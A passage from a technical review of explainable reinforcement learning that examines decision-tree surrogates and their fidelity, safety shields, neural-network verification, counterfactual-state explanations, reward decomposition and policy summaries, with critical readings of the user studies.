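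They got a stable tree by replacing the oracle with a classical controller designed to be stable. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. If such a function exists on a region around the goal, the system must settle. A solver found one in 3.9 seconds, and the proven region includes every state whose four inputs are all within 0.03 of the goal. The proof again used approximate equations of motion, though the approximation was closer this time.

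### Why a proof about the tree is not a proof about the network

Suppose a company runs the network and offers the proof about the tree as evidence that its product is safe. The argument needs these premises:

- The tree meets the specification in every state of a stated set.
- The network does what the tree does.
- The specification captures what people want.
- The model of the environment is accurate wherever the agent will operate.

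The solver proved only that the tree meets the specification, assuming the model is correct. It did not prove that the network behaves like the tree. In toy Pong, the tree's counterexample was not a counterexample for the network it came from, and Bastani and colleagues add in a footnote that they had "no way of knowing" whether the network had other counterexamples. By the same logic, a proof that the repaired tree never loses doesn't show that the network never loses. In a sense, the repair even made the tree less like the network, because people supplied the new node instead of the oracle.

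A high fidelity score is the usual evidence that a network does what its surrogate does. But a tree that chooses the same action as the network in 99% of steps will disagree with it about ten times in an episode of 1,000 steps. If disagreements are independent, the chance of an episode without any is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Most disagreements may be harmless, but if one in a hundred is harmful, like going right from cell 3 on a wet floor, about 9.5% of episodes will include at least one harmful disagreement.

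For a 99% chance of no disagreement in 1,000 steps, the disagreement rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, a tester would need to check about 300,000 independent states without finding a disagreement. Neighbouring states in an episode are very similar, so in practice the tester would need to check many more.

Even this would cover only the kinds of states the tester sampled. Fidelity measured while the tree is in control may not hold when the network is in control, and measuring it both ways would still miss states that neither visits. Applying the proof to the network would require showing that the tree and network agree in every state where a different action could break the specification. That would mean verifying the network, which the tree was meant to avoid.

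A policy can agree with the best one at almost every step and still earn far less. Bastani and colleagues construct a long corridor in which the agent starts in the middle. The best policy walks left and, one step before the end, turns down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left agrees with it at every step except that turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees at every step until the last, yet collects a reward only slightly smaller than T at the right-hand end.

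VIPER's weights deal with this problem by letting the tree disagree with the network where that doesn't affect the reward. This is sensible for building a good player, but it makes the tree a worse explanation of the network. The 769-node and 7,967-node trees both play Pong perfectly, and the smaller one is probably simpler partly because it doesn't match the network's actions where they have little effect on the reward.

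Correlated inputs also make it hard to tell from a tree which inputs the network uses. In normal play of Pong, the enemy's height and the ball's height are 99.9% correlated, so a tree that tests one would have almost the same fidelity as a tree that tests the other, and CART could pick either for reasons unrelated to the network. The Pong tree that Kohler and colleagues extracted tests the enemy's height in one of its six conditions, but experiments with a hidden or motionless enemy were needed to show that such networks depend on it.

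A program can also match a policy perfectly without revealing the reason for it. Kohler and colleagues extracted a program from a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which is to apply 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program matched the rule with 100% accuracy, but its conditions subtract the number of days or the plant's biomass from the amount of nitrogen and compare the results with numbers such as −930.64. An expert endorsed the inputs the program relies on, but someone who saw only the program would struggle to guess the three dates.

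The premises about the specification and the model would matter even if the tree and the network were identical. An engineer who needed a stable machine could have had a correct proof that the cart-pole policy never drops the pole and still had the wrong controller. The cart-pole proofs also hold only for approximate equations.

### Logic rules and a closer look at fidelity

A single fidelity score doesn't show which decisions the surrogate gets wrong. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for surrogates made of logic rules. A person first defines a vocabulary, such as "carrying nothing" or "another robot to the east at distance 2". A program called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the recorded states and actions. For two robots that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse,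 one learned rule is to go forward when carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north, which makes sense. Another is to go forward when carrying a wanted shelf and another robot is in view to the east, but it is harder to see why those conditions would be a reason to go forward.

They propose four measures for such rules. The activation rate is the share of the agent's actions that the rules would also have produced. Feature coverage is how much of the rule set mentions a given feature. Syntactic distance is the share of rules that two rule sets don't have in common, and semantic distance is how much their recommended actions differ in the same states. Two rule sets can have a large syntactic distance but a small semantic distance, since differently worded rules can recommend the same actions.

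In the warehouse, the activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. Veronese and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the rules become more accurate explanations. They may be right, but even at the peak about 70% of the behaviour was outside the rules, which is too much to treat them as a description of the policy. The rate was much higher for picking up or putting down a shelf than for movement, perhaps because there are many routes to a shelf but only one way to load it. It also stayed fairly high when they tested the rules in larger warehouses, while the rates for movement fell.

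The activation rate counts how often the rules include the action the agent took, but not how often they include an action it didn't take. A rule to go forward in every state would therefore score 100% for "forward". ILASP's search penalises such rules, but someone comparing rule sets by activation rate alone could be misled.

### Running the tree instead of the network

The obvious solution is to discard the network after training and let the tree control the agent. The proof then applies to the policy in use, and the tree's fidelity to the network no longer matters. Bastani and colleagues intended their trees for this use. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents. They measured the trees' performance rather than how closely the trees match the networks, explicitly because they want to deploy the trees.

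I find this reply convincing where it is available, but it has costs.

A decision tree can perform worse than the network it was extracted from. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Bastani and colleagues' tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of about 4%. Kohler and colleagues found that programs of up to 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but failed to control two other simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

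Some of the loss comes from imitation rather than from the tree's size. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) skip the network and search directly for the best tree of a given size. Their method, OMDT, solves a single optimisation program that maximises the sum of x(s, a) times the reward, where x(s, a) is how often the agent takes action a in state s. Some constraints make these frequencies consistent with how the environment moves between states. Others require one test at each node and one action at each leaf, and force x(s, a) to zero unless the tree takes action a in state s.

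The table compares trees with at most seven tests, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy of any size scores 1.

| Environment | States | VIPER | OMDT after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR puzzle | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

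Frozen lake is a slippery grid with holes. The best unrestricted policy often passes through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy that policy's actions there. But the small tree was not good enough to reach that side, and it fell into holes on the left that those leaves could have helped it avoid. OMDT came close to the best possible score in 8 of the 13 environments, so a readable policy sometimes loses almost no performance. However, OMDT needs a complete model of the environment, and within two hours it proved its tree was the best of its size in only seven environments.

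A second drawback is that trees need meaningful inputs. A test on the brightness of one pixel would be useless, so the Pong tree received the ball's position and speed, and Kohler and colleagues took the positions of objects from the game's memory. A robot with a camera would need another program, probably a neural network, to find the objects, and a proof about the tree wouldn't cover that program's mistakes. The list of objects can also leave out something important. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn to watch its oxygen in Seaquest if the oxygen bar isn't on the list.

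Finally, many trees are too large to read. The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, 4,879 of them leaves, and even the Pong tree has 385 leaves. A solver can handle the Pong tree in seconds, but no one could keep track of it all. A tree can therefore be provable without being readable, as VIPER's often are. Kohler and colleagues make the same criticism, and keep their own programs short by allowing tests on the difference between two inputs, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's.

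These trees are written as Python code that a person can edit. In Seaquest, the game gives no reward for bringing rescued divers to the surface, so agents don't do it. Adding one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver on board raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one condition in the tree used the enemy's height, and replacing it with the ball's height prevented the usual drop in performance when the enemy stands still. The researchers already knew about both faults from earlier work, so these edits are better evidence that short programs are easy to repair than that reading them reveals faults.

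### Shields: proving safety without replacing the network

A shield leaves the network in control but blocks unsafe actions. The safety guarantee then applies to the network and the shield together, whatever the network has learned. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute a shield and explain it with decision trees.

The program needs a model of the environment and a safety specification. For every state and action, it calculates the probability of breaking the specification if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if this risk is below a threshold that the user sets. A state is safe if all actions pass, critical if only some do, dangerous if none do, and unsafe if the agent has already broken the specification. In dangerous states the shield allows only the least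 risky action.

For the robot on the strip, with a threshold of zero, the only critical state is cell 3 on a wet floor, where the shield blocks "right" and allows "left". In cell 2 it can allow both, because the robot can still turn back from cell 3. With this shield, a robot following the policy "always go right" never enters the pit. In a wet episode, though, it moves between cells 2 and 3 forever, because the policy sends it right from cell 2 and the shield forces it left from cell 3.

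Shields are usually very large lookup tables, so they are as hard to read as the network. Rieder and colleagues explain them in levels, using decision trees. One tree sorts states into the four categories. For a critical or dangerous state, another tree gives the allowed actions and the conditions behind them. If the user asks about a blocked action, a third tree shows the likely consequences. In their example, a car at position 3 is approaching an object at position 7. The state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and only braking is allowed because the distance is less than 5 metres. If the car kept its speed, it would reach position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

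The shield for a simulated three-lane highway has 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes, compared with 57 for the tree of categories and an average of about 45 for the trees of allowed actions. The tree of categories puts every state in the model into the right category, so fidelity isn't a problem, because the explanation always matches the verified shield on which states are risky.

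It does so by explaining less, since a driver can learn why the car may not accelerate, but not why the network selected that action or why it chose one permitted lane over another. The method also needs a model with a finite number of states, and the trees are compact partly because people supplied helpful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work.

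### Verifying the network itself

Bastani and colleagues argued for trees because networks were slow to verify in 2018. Verification has since become much faster for controllers with known equations of motion. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that treats the network, the equations and a Lyapunov function as a single calculation. For a box of states, it computes a linear bound on the result. If the bound shows that the Lyapunov function decreases everywhere in the box, the box is finished. If not, the verifier cuts the box in two and tries again, since bounds are tighter on smaller boxes. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier also searches for counterexamples, and it returns "unknown" if it runs out of time without finding a proof or a counterexample.

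An "unknown" result becomes more likely as systems grow. Harapanahalli and Coogan note in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) that exact methods can be hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. In *Hyperlyve* (2026), Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues reduce this difficulty by dividing the states into regions where the Lyapunov function is linear and checking the regions in parallel. They prove stability for systems that other leading verifiers could not handle. They also show that checking such a function is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

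Another limit is how long a guarantee lasts. Many verifiers track the set of states a system could reach after each step. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, the approximation errors build up, so these tools can cover only a limited number of steps. The paper's solution resembles the toy Pong proof. A network verifier checks a manageable property of the controller, and a separate mathematical proof shows that this property keeps the system safe indefinitely.

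All of these proofs still need a model of the system being controlled. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) involves proving the stability of a network that flies a drone, but the drone's equations are a small neural network trained to approximate the real ones, so a successful proof applies to that approximation. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also assumes known dynamics. It makes the proof easier by training the controller and the Lyapunov function together, with a design that guarantees positive energy away from the goal, so the verifier only has to check that the energy falls.

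For a small controller with good equations, an engineer no longer needs a tree to get a proof, and verifying the network directly avoids the question of whether a tree matches it. A tree is still easier to repair. When Z3 found the flaw in the toy Pong policy, adding one node fixed it, whereas an engineer with a counterexample for a network usually has to retrain the network and run the verifier again.

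## Counterfactual states and a Space Invaders agent with a hidden flaw

A person watching an agent often wants to know just what would have had to be different for it to do something else, not its whole rule. A counterfactual state shows this. If a policy takes action a in state s, a counterfactual state s′ is a state as close to s as possible in which the policy takes a different action, a′. For example, the good robot goes left in cell 3 when the floor is wet and right when it is dry, so the dry state is a counterfactual for the wet one. Anyone can find such a state by looking when the robot has only eight states, but for an agent that plays from a screen, a program has to generate the image of one.

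### Drawing a screen on which the agent would act differently

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a set of networks to draw such screens for Atari agents. The program works in four steps:

1. The agent's own network turns the screen into 256 numbers, z, from which its last layer computes the action probabilities π(z).
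2. A separate encoder compresses the same screen into 16 numbers. During training, another network tries to guess the action probabilities from these 16 numbers, and the encoder learns to leave it as uncertain as possible. The 16 numbers then describe the scene but not what the agent will do in it.
3. The program moves the agent's internal state until a′ becomes more likely. It first converts z into a smoother set of 128 numbers, w, because small moves among the original 256 often lead to nonsense images.
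4. A generator draws a new screen from the 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

The move in step 3 minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′))

where w₀ is the starting point. The first term keeps the new point close to the old one, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. Because the encoder has removed the information about the action, the generator has to get it from the probabilities, so changing them changes the picture.

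In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but removing one alien makes it move right. The program subtracts one picture from the other and highlights the difference in blue. Some generated pictures are impossible in the game. One Seaquest screen had two submarines, although the game only ever has one, and small objects such as shots sometimes vanish. Thirty people rated images for realism from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a stripped-down version of the program 1.93.

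### Sixty people look for a blind agent

To test whether the pictures were useful, Olson and colleagues needed an agent with a flaw that people couldn't spot by watching it play. Hiding half the screen from the agent made it play only in the other half, and hiding the bullets made it shelter behind the barriers for most of the game, so they hid the agent's own ship instead. After 160 million training steps, this agent scored about as well as a normal one.

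The 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning, played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent was malfunctioning, and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. Next they studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and ticked the objects that each agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the same questions again.

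Half of them saw generated counterfactual states. The other half saw real screens from a store of 25 million. Among the screens on which the agent had acted differently, a nearest-neighbour search picked the one whose internal numbers z were most similar to those of the original screen.

| | Generated states (30 people) | Nearest neighbours (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent, before | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
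| Picked the flawed agent, after | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
| Named the exact flaw, before | 0% | 0% |
| Named the exact flaw, after | 60% | 17% |

The rise from 57% to 90% is therefore for picking out the faulty agent, not for diagnosing it. Sixty per cent named the fault, which is still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The nearest-neighbour group barely beat guessing. Olson and colleagues conclude that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation", but the fall from 19 people to 14 was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). (One sentence in their results reports a significant improvement for the nearest-neighbour group too, which their own counts contradict.)

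The generated states revealed the flaw because the ship never moved in any of the flawed agent's pictures. The real screens found by the search often showed the ship somewhere else, so the highlights marked it as if it mattered. This change in position was almost inevitable because the flawed agent's internal numbers contain nothing about where its ship is, so the search did not favor screens with the ship in the same place.

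The result is good evidence, but only for a fairly easy task, since participants knew that one of two agents was faulty and chose the fault from a list of four. Several said the chart of their own answers helped them, but both groups had it, so it can't explain the gap between them. A bigger concern is that Olson and colleagues used a stronger generator setting for the flawed agent to make the changes more visible, so the agents were not the only difference between the two sets of pictures. A later method built on different networks also left the blind agent's ship unchanged, which makes it less likely that the clue came from the settings.

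### Pictures that more often change the action

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) introduced that later method in *GANterfactual-RL*. They noticed that Olson's training never checks whether the agent would take action a′ when shown the finished picture. The program changes the agent's internal numbers and draws a picture to match, but the agent may produce different numbers when it processes that picture.

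Their alternative treats the problem as image translation, like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. Screens are grouped by the action the agent takes, such as going left or right, and a network called StarGAN learns to convert screens from one group to another. Training penalises a converted screen if a second network can tell it from a real one, if that network predicts an action other than the target action a′, or if translating it back fails to restore the original. The method needs only recorded screens and actions, not the agent's weights.

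When Huber and colleagues fed pictures from both methods back to five agents, their own pictures produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases and Olson's in 17% to 28%. Some of the failures may come from the test, which repeated one frame four times instead of using four successive frames. Even so, more than four in five of the pictures from Olson's method failed for the two Space Invaders agents in Olson's study. People had found the blind agent with the help of pictures that mostly were not counterfactual states in the strict sense, but for that task they only needed to notice which object never changed.

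To understand a strategy, people also need to know how objects have to change. Huber and colleagues trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. They rewarded one with the game's normal score, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts, one only for eating power pills, and one for each step it stayed alive. Participants saw five screens per agent and tried to pick the objects that mattered most to its strategy. People who saw only the screens averaged 0.80 out of three points, those who also saw Olson's pictures averaged 1.18, and those who saw the new pictures averaged 1.65.

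Each group started with 30 people, and 30, 28 and 23 remained after exclusions. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could not apply to people who weren't shown any. Removing inattentive people from only some groups could account for part of the difference.

The better understanding didn't help people choose an agent. All three groups did about equally well when asked which agent should play for them to score more points or to survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also requires knowing the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but the survival agent lasted about 6,490 steps and scored 944 points, while the blue-ghost agent lasted roughly 700 steps and scored 2,036. The pictures didn't make people more satisfied either. People who saw Olson's were significantly less satisfied than people who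 saw none, and some in both picture groups complained about visual artefacts.

### An exact search on the strip of cells

If a state consists of a few named factors, a program can search for counterfactual states without generating images. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) defines the distance between two states as the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus one for each categorical factor that differs. States at distance 1 are neighbours. A state's robustness region is the set of states the program can reach from it, one neighbour at a time, without the policy's action changing. Its minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states where the policy chooses a different action.

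The robot's state has a numerical factor, the cell, and a categorical one, the floor. The good policy looks like this:

| Floor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Wet | Left | Left | Left | Right |

Suppose someone asks why the robot goes left from cell 3 on a wet floor. The program queries the policy in the three neighbouring states. Cell 2 on a wet floor also gives "left", so it joins the region. Cell 4 on a wet floor and cell 3 on a dry floor both give "right", so they are counterfactuals at distance 1. The search continues from cell 2, adds cell 1 on a wet floor, reaches the dry versions of cells 1 and 2, and stops. The region has three states, and there are two minimal counterfactuals.

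This breadth-first search checks all states at one distance before going further, so it can't miss a nearer counterfactual. It resembles the way Bastani's team computed robustness for decision trees, but it works on any deterministic policy that a program can query, and it returns the states as well as a distance. Its results always match the real policy because they come from querying that policy.

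Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to Taxi, a 5-by-5 grid in which an agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. When the taxi was beside the passenger, the trained agent chose "pick up", and the region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. In a state where the taxi had to drive to the passenger, a half-trained agent went the wrong way, and its region contained one state. The fully trained agent went the right way, and its region contained 125 of the 500 states. Elashkin and Grumberg infer that training shrinks the regions for actions that need precision and enlarges those for navigation.

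That seems plausible, but they report it for very few states, and size alone is a poor sign of quality. For the faulty policy "always go right", the region contains all eight of the robot's states, so there is no counterfactual. The region is this large because the policy is faulty and goes right even when there is a wet floor in front of a pit. A reviewer who knew about the pit would see the problem immediately.

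### Large state spaces and states that never occur

The number of states to search grows quickly with the number of changes allowed. With 38 categorical factors of ten values each, 342 states are one change away, about 57,000 are two changes away and about 6.1 million are three changes away. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version of the search that stops at the distance of the first counterfactual, which helps only if one is close. On raw pixels, even a counterfactual found quickly would be of little use, since changing one pixel might change the action without helping a person understand it.

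The result also depends on how the developer describes the state. From cell 1 on a wet floor, the nearest counterfactual is the same cell on a dry floor, and cell 4 is three steps away. If the developer had declared the cell number categorical, cell 4 would be as near as the dry floor.

A state can also be near by this measure and never occur. The robot starts in cell 1, and on a wet floor the only way to cell 4 leads into the pit, so the robot is never in cell 4 on a wet floor in any episode. Such a state can help test the policy's logic, but it is useless as advice. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) instead searches through sequences of actions from the current state, preferring short ones that the agent is likely to take and that reliably lead to the other action. In the paper's example, an agent needs either a red or a blue key. The explanation "It would have gone to the door if it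 had the red key" is misleading if the agent always goes for the blue one.

In their small grid world, every state that this search found was possible under the rules, compared with 76% of the states produced by GANterfactual-RL. For an agent with a tenth of the training, GANterfactual-RL's share of possible states fell to 47%. The search found no state in about a quarter of cases, but in most of those a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

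*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) repeats the comparison on an agent that moves bicycles between five docking stations and observes 38 features. Of the states produced by the trained generator, 82% were physically possible; the others broke rules such as a station's capacity. All the states found by search were possible, but finding one took between 35 and 191 seconds, while the generator took less than a millisecond. Search is therefore fast enough for an engineer investigating a past fault, but too slow for an operator deciding whether to intervene.

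### From "would change if" to "because"

From "the robot would have gone right if the floor had been dry", we can infer "the robot went left because the floor was wet", provided the counterfactual is exact and changes only that one factor. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) uses the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X alone would change Y. This is easy to test on a policy, because a policy is a function whose inputs anyone can set. In this example, changing only the floor from wet to dry changes the robot's direction, so the wet floor counts as a direct cause.

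However, "Because it was in cell 3 and not cell 4" is equally true. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) calls this the Rashomon effect, where several counterfactuals are valid and it is unclear which to show. In the Taxi example, the starting state has nine neighbours under the distance rule. The robustness region can hold at most two states besides the starting state, so the agent must act differently in at least seven of the neighbours. A program that shows one of those seven has picked a reason arbitrarily. White and d'Avila Garcez object that a single counterfactual also omits how much each cause matters and how causes interact. They want an equation for the system's behaviour near the case in question, with counterfactuals to illustrate it. A robustness region supplies some of this information, since it shows which combinations of changes don't affect the action.

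The reverse inference, from "the counterfactual does not change X" to "the agent ignores X", is much weaker. From cell 1 on a wet floor, the only minimal counterfactual changes the floor, yet the policy also depends on the cell. Participants in the Space Invaders study made this kind of inference when they concluded that an agent couldn't see its ship because the ship never moved in the counterfactuals. They were right, and ten pictures are better evidence than one, but an object may stay the same only because changing something else was easier.

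Another difficulty is that generated pictures often change several things at once. In the tutorial for that study, the example picture moved the ship under a barrier and repaired the barrier. Either change alone might have been enough to alter the agent's action, or both might have been necessary. To find out, someone would have to undo them one at a time and query the agent again.

Even a perfect counterfactual leaves out the purpose of an action. The robot's two minimal counterfactuals don't mention the pit, which is the reason its developer would give. Another robot trained on different rewards could have the same eight entries in its table, and therefore the same counterfactuals. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction for predictive models, whose counterfactuals explain what causes the model's output, not necessarily what causes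 anything in the world. The Pong agents that used the enemy's paddle to locate the ball are an example.

Huber and colleagues overinterpret their opening example, in which a Pac-Man agent avoids the shortest path to a pill but takes it once the ghost is gone. They say this indicates that the agent "is afraid of the ghost", but it shows only that the ghost's presence changed the route. A better test of avoidance would be to move the ghost to other corridors and check whether the agent consistently turns away from it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly propose letting people who want to contest an automated decision try a limited number of their own counterfactuals, instead of giving them one that a program has chosen.

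## Reward decomposition and policy summaries in game-playing agents

Reward decomposition can explain the purpose of an action, which a counterfactual leaves out. Many reward functions are already sums of terms with obvious names, such as penalties for crashing and for using fuel, but a standard agent receives only the total. If the developer provides the terms separately, the agent can learn a Q-value for each.

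### Comparing two actions, reward by reward

Write R_c(s, a) for the part of the reward that belongs to type c. The full reward is the sum of these parts, and the Q-values add up in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Q_c(s, a) is an ordinary Q-value that counts only rewards of type c. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose the floor of the robot's strip is damp in every episode, and moving right from cell 3 leads into the pit one time in five. The robot is in cell 1, and γ = 0.99.

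| Reward | Left | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small treasure | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Large treasure | 0 | 7.76 | +7.76 |
| Pit | 0 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Total | 1.00 | 6.78 | +5.78 |

The large treasure contributes 0.8 × 0.99³ × 10 and the pit 0.2 × 0.99² × (−5). The robot goes right because the treasure outweighs a one-in-five chance of the pit. A reviewer who finds that risk unacceptable can change the pit penalty, which would have to be about 35 instead of 5 before the robot turned left.

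In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. It is hard to read with a dozen rewards, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. This contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and the smallest set of disadvantages that makes each of those advantages necessary. Here the disadvantages add up to 1.98, and the large treasure alone outweighs them. Any single disadvantage is enough to make the large treasure necessary, so the tie-breaking rule picks the largest disadvantage, which is the small treasure. The shortened explanation therefore leaves out the pit, the one item a safety reviewer would want to see.

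### Learning parts that match the policy

Learning the component Q-values correctly is harder than adding them up. After each move, the program shifts Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′), so the result depends on which next action a′ it assumes. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three choices of a′.

HRA, a method designed to speed up learning, values each reward as if the agent will always take the best action for that reward alone. On the damp strip, the small-treasure part of "right" is therefore 0.98 instead of 0, as if the robot would turn back, and the pit part is 0, as if it would never risk the crossing. The total is 8.74, which no real policy could achieve. In a grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs, an HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Its Q-values for staying there included gold that it never collected.

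A decomposed version of SARSA, another standard learning algorithm, updates its value estimates using the next action the agent takes in training. Some of those actions are random because the agent has to explore, so the values estimated for each part of the reward reflect a less skilled agent than the finished one.

The third method, drQ, finds the action with the highest total and uses it to update every part. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when the Q-values fit in a table, the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks. In the grid world, where the researchers could calculate the correct values, the network versions of drQ and SARSA came very close to them.

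Reward decomposition also helped the team find problems in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket. Near the ground, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, the extra rewards developers add to guide learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. The HRA agent also predicted large positive returns from rewards that can only be negative. The team traced this to small errors early in training that later updates amplified. A single Q-value could easily have hidden both problems. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends this kind of diagnosis to actor-critic algorithms.

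### Choosing which moments to show

Reward bars explain one state at a time, so someone has to decide which states are worth looking at. A policy summary is a short selection of moments meant to convey how an agent behaves overall. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select them by importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

VIPER uses the same gap to weight its training data. The program plays a number of games, keeps a list of the highest-scoring states, and saves a clip around each. In Amir and Amir's experiments, a summary had five clips taken from 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man. Each clip had 40 states, ten of them after the important one. The top five states can be nearly identical, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces the old state only if the new one scores higher.

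Forty people then chose which of two agents should play for them, with a bonus for picking the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic version for the hardest pair of agents to tell apart. So selecting clips by importance helps people judge ability, at least when the agents differ in skill.

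A summary can still miss the most important difference. In the earlier example, the robot's floor is wet in one episode in a hundred. For the good policy, cell 1 scores 8.70 on a dry floor but 0.02 on a wet one, where a wrong step does little harm. Cell 3 on a wet floor would also score highly, but a robot following this policy never goes there. Its five clips will therefore all show dry crossings and leave out its only precaution.

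A faulty robot that learned only on dry floors and ignores the sensor has the same Q-values for cell 1 whether the floor is wet or dry, so five clips starting there will miss the wet floor with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. A viewer would then see the same summary for the safe robot and the unsafe one.

Amir and Amir acknowledge part of this problem: the scores come from the agent's own Q-values, so a poor agent may not give a high score to the states people care about. They also note that a summary doesn't show how often each situation occurs, so a viewer may give too much weight to a rare emergency. The formula is sensitive to the number of actions, since the worst of many actions may be one no agent would consider. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the gap between the best and second-best actions for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline. Its own method compares two agents by showing moments where they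 disagree. For the two robots, this method would select the wet floor as soon as a simulation included it.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. The agent had six types of reward, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

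All participants saw the map, the agent's action and the score. The control group saw nothing more, a second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars for each action, and a fourth saw both. Each reward had its own saliency map, produced by perturbing an object's properties, such as its health, instead of blurring the screen. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's attack before they saw its choice and the explanation.

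Anderson and colleagues measured participants' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the agent worked, by asking them at the end to describe its method. Researchers labelled the answers using 18 codes. Four basic concepts, such as the aim of maximising the score, were worth 25% each, with small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for errors.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), probably because participants learned different things from the two explanations. Thirty-six of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent maximised its score had seen reward bars, and 10 of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps.

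Reward bars may still be useful alone, because each group had only about 30 people and a moderate effect could easily have missed significance. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the two groups with bars and compared them with the two without, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). But half of the pooled group with bars had also seen the maps, so this result doesn't show that bars help on their own. The study supports giving people both but doesn't establish that both are necessary.

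Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy losses from damaging friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy. The agent had learned with decomposed SARSA, so its Q-values reflected the random attacks on friends that it had made while exploring. Once trained, it appeared to attack friends only when it had no other option. The bars accurately showed the agent's predictions, but those predictions were wrong about its future behaviour.

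At three decision points, however, the group with both explanations made the least accurate predictions and the control group the most accurate. People given both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

### Summaries crossed with reward bars

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) independently varied whether HIGHLIGHTS or random sampling chose the moments and whether people saw reward bars. Groups with bars saw a still image of each moment beside its bars, while the other groups watched short videos.

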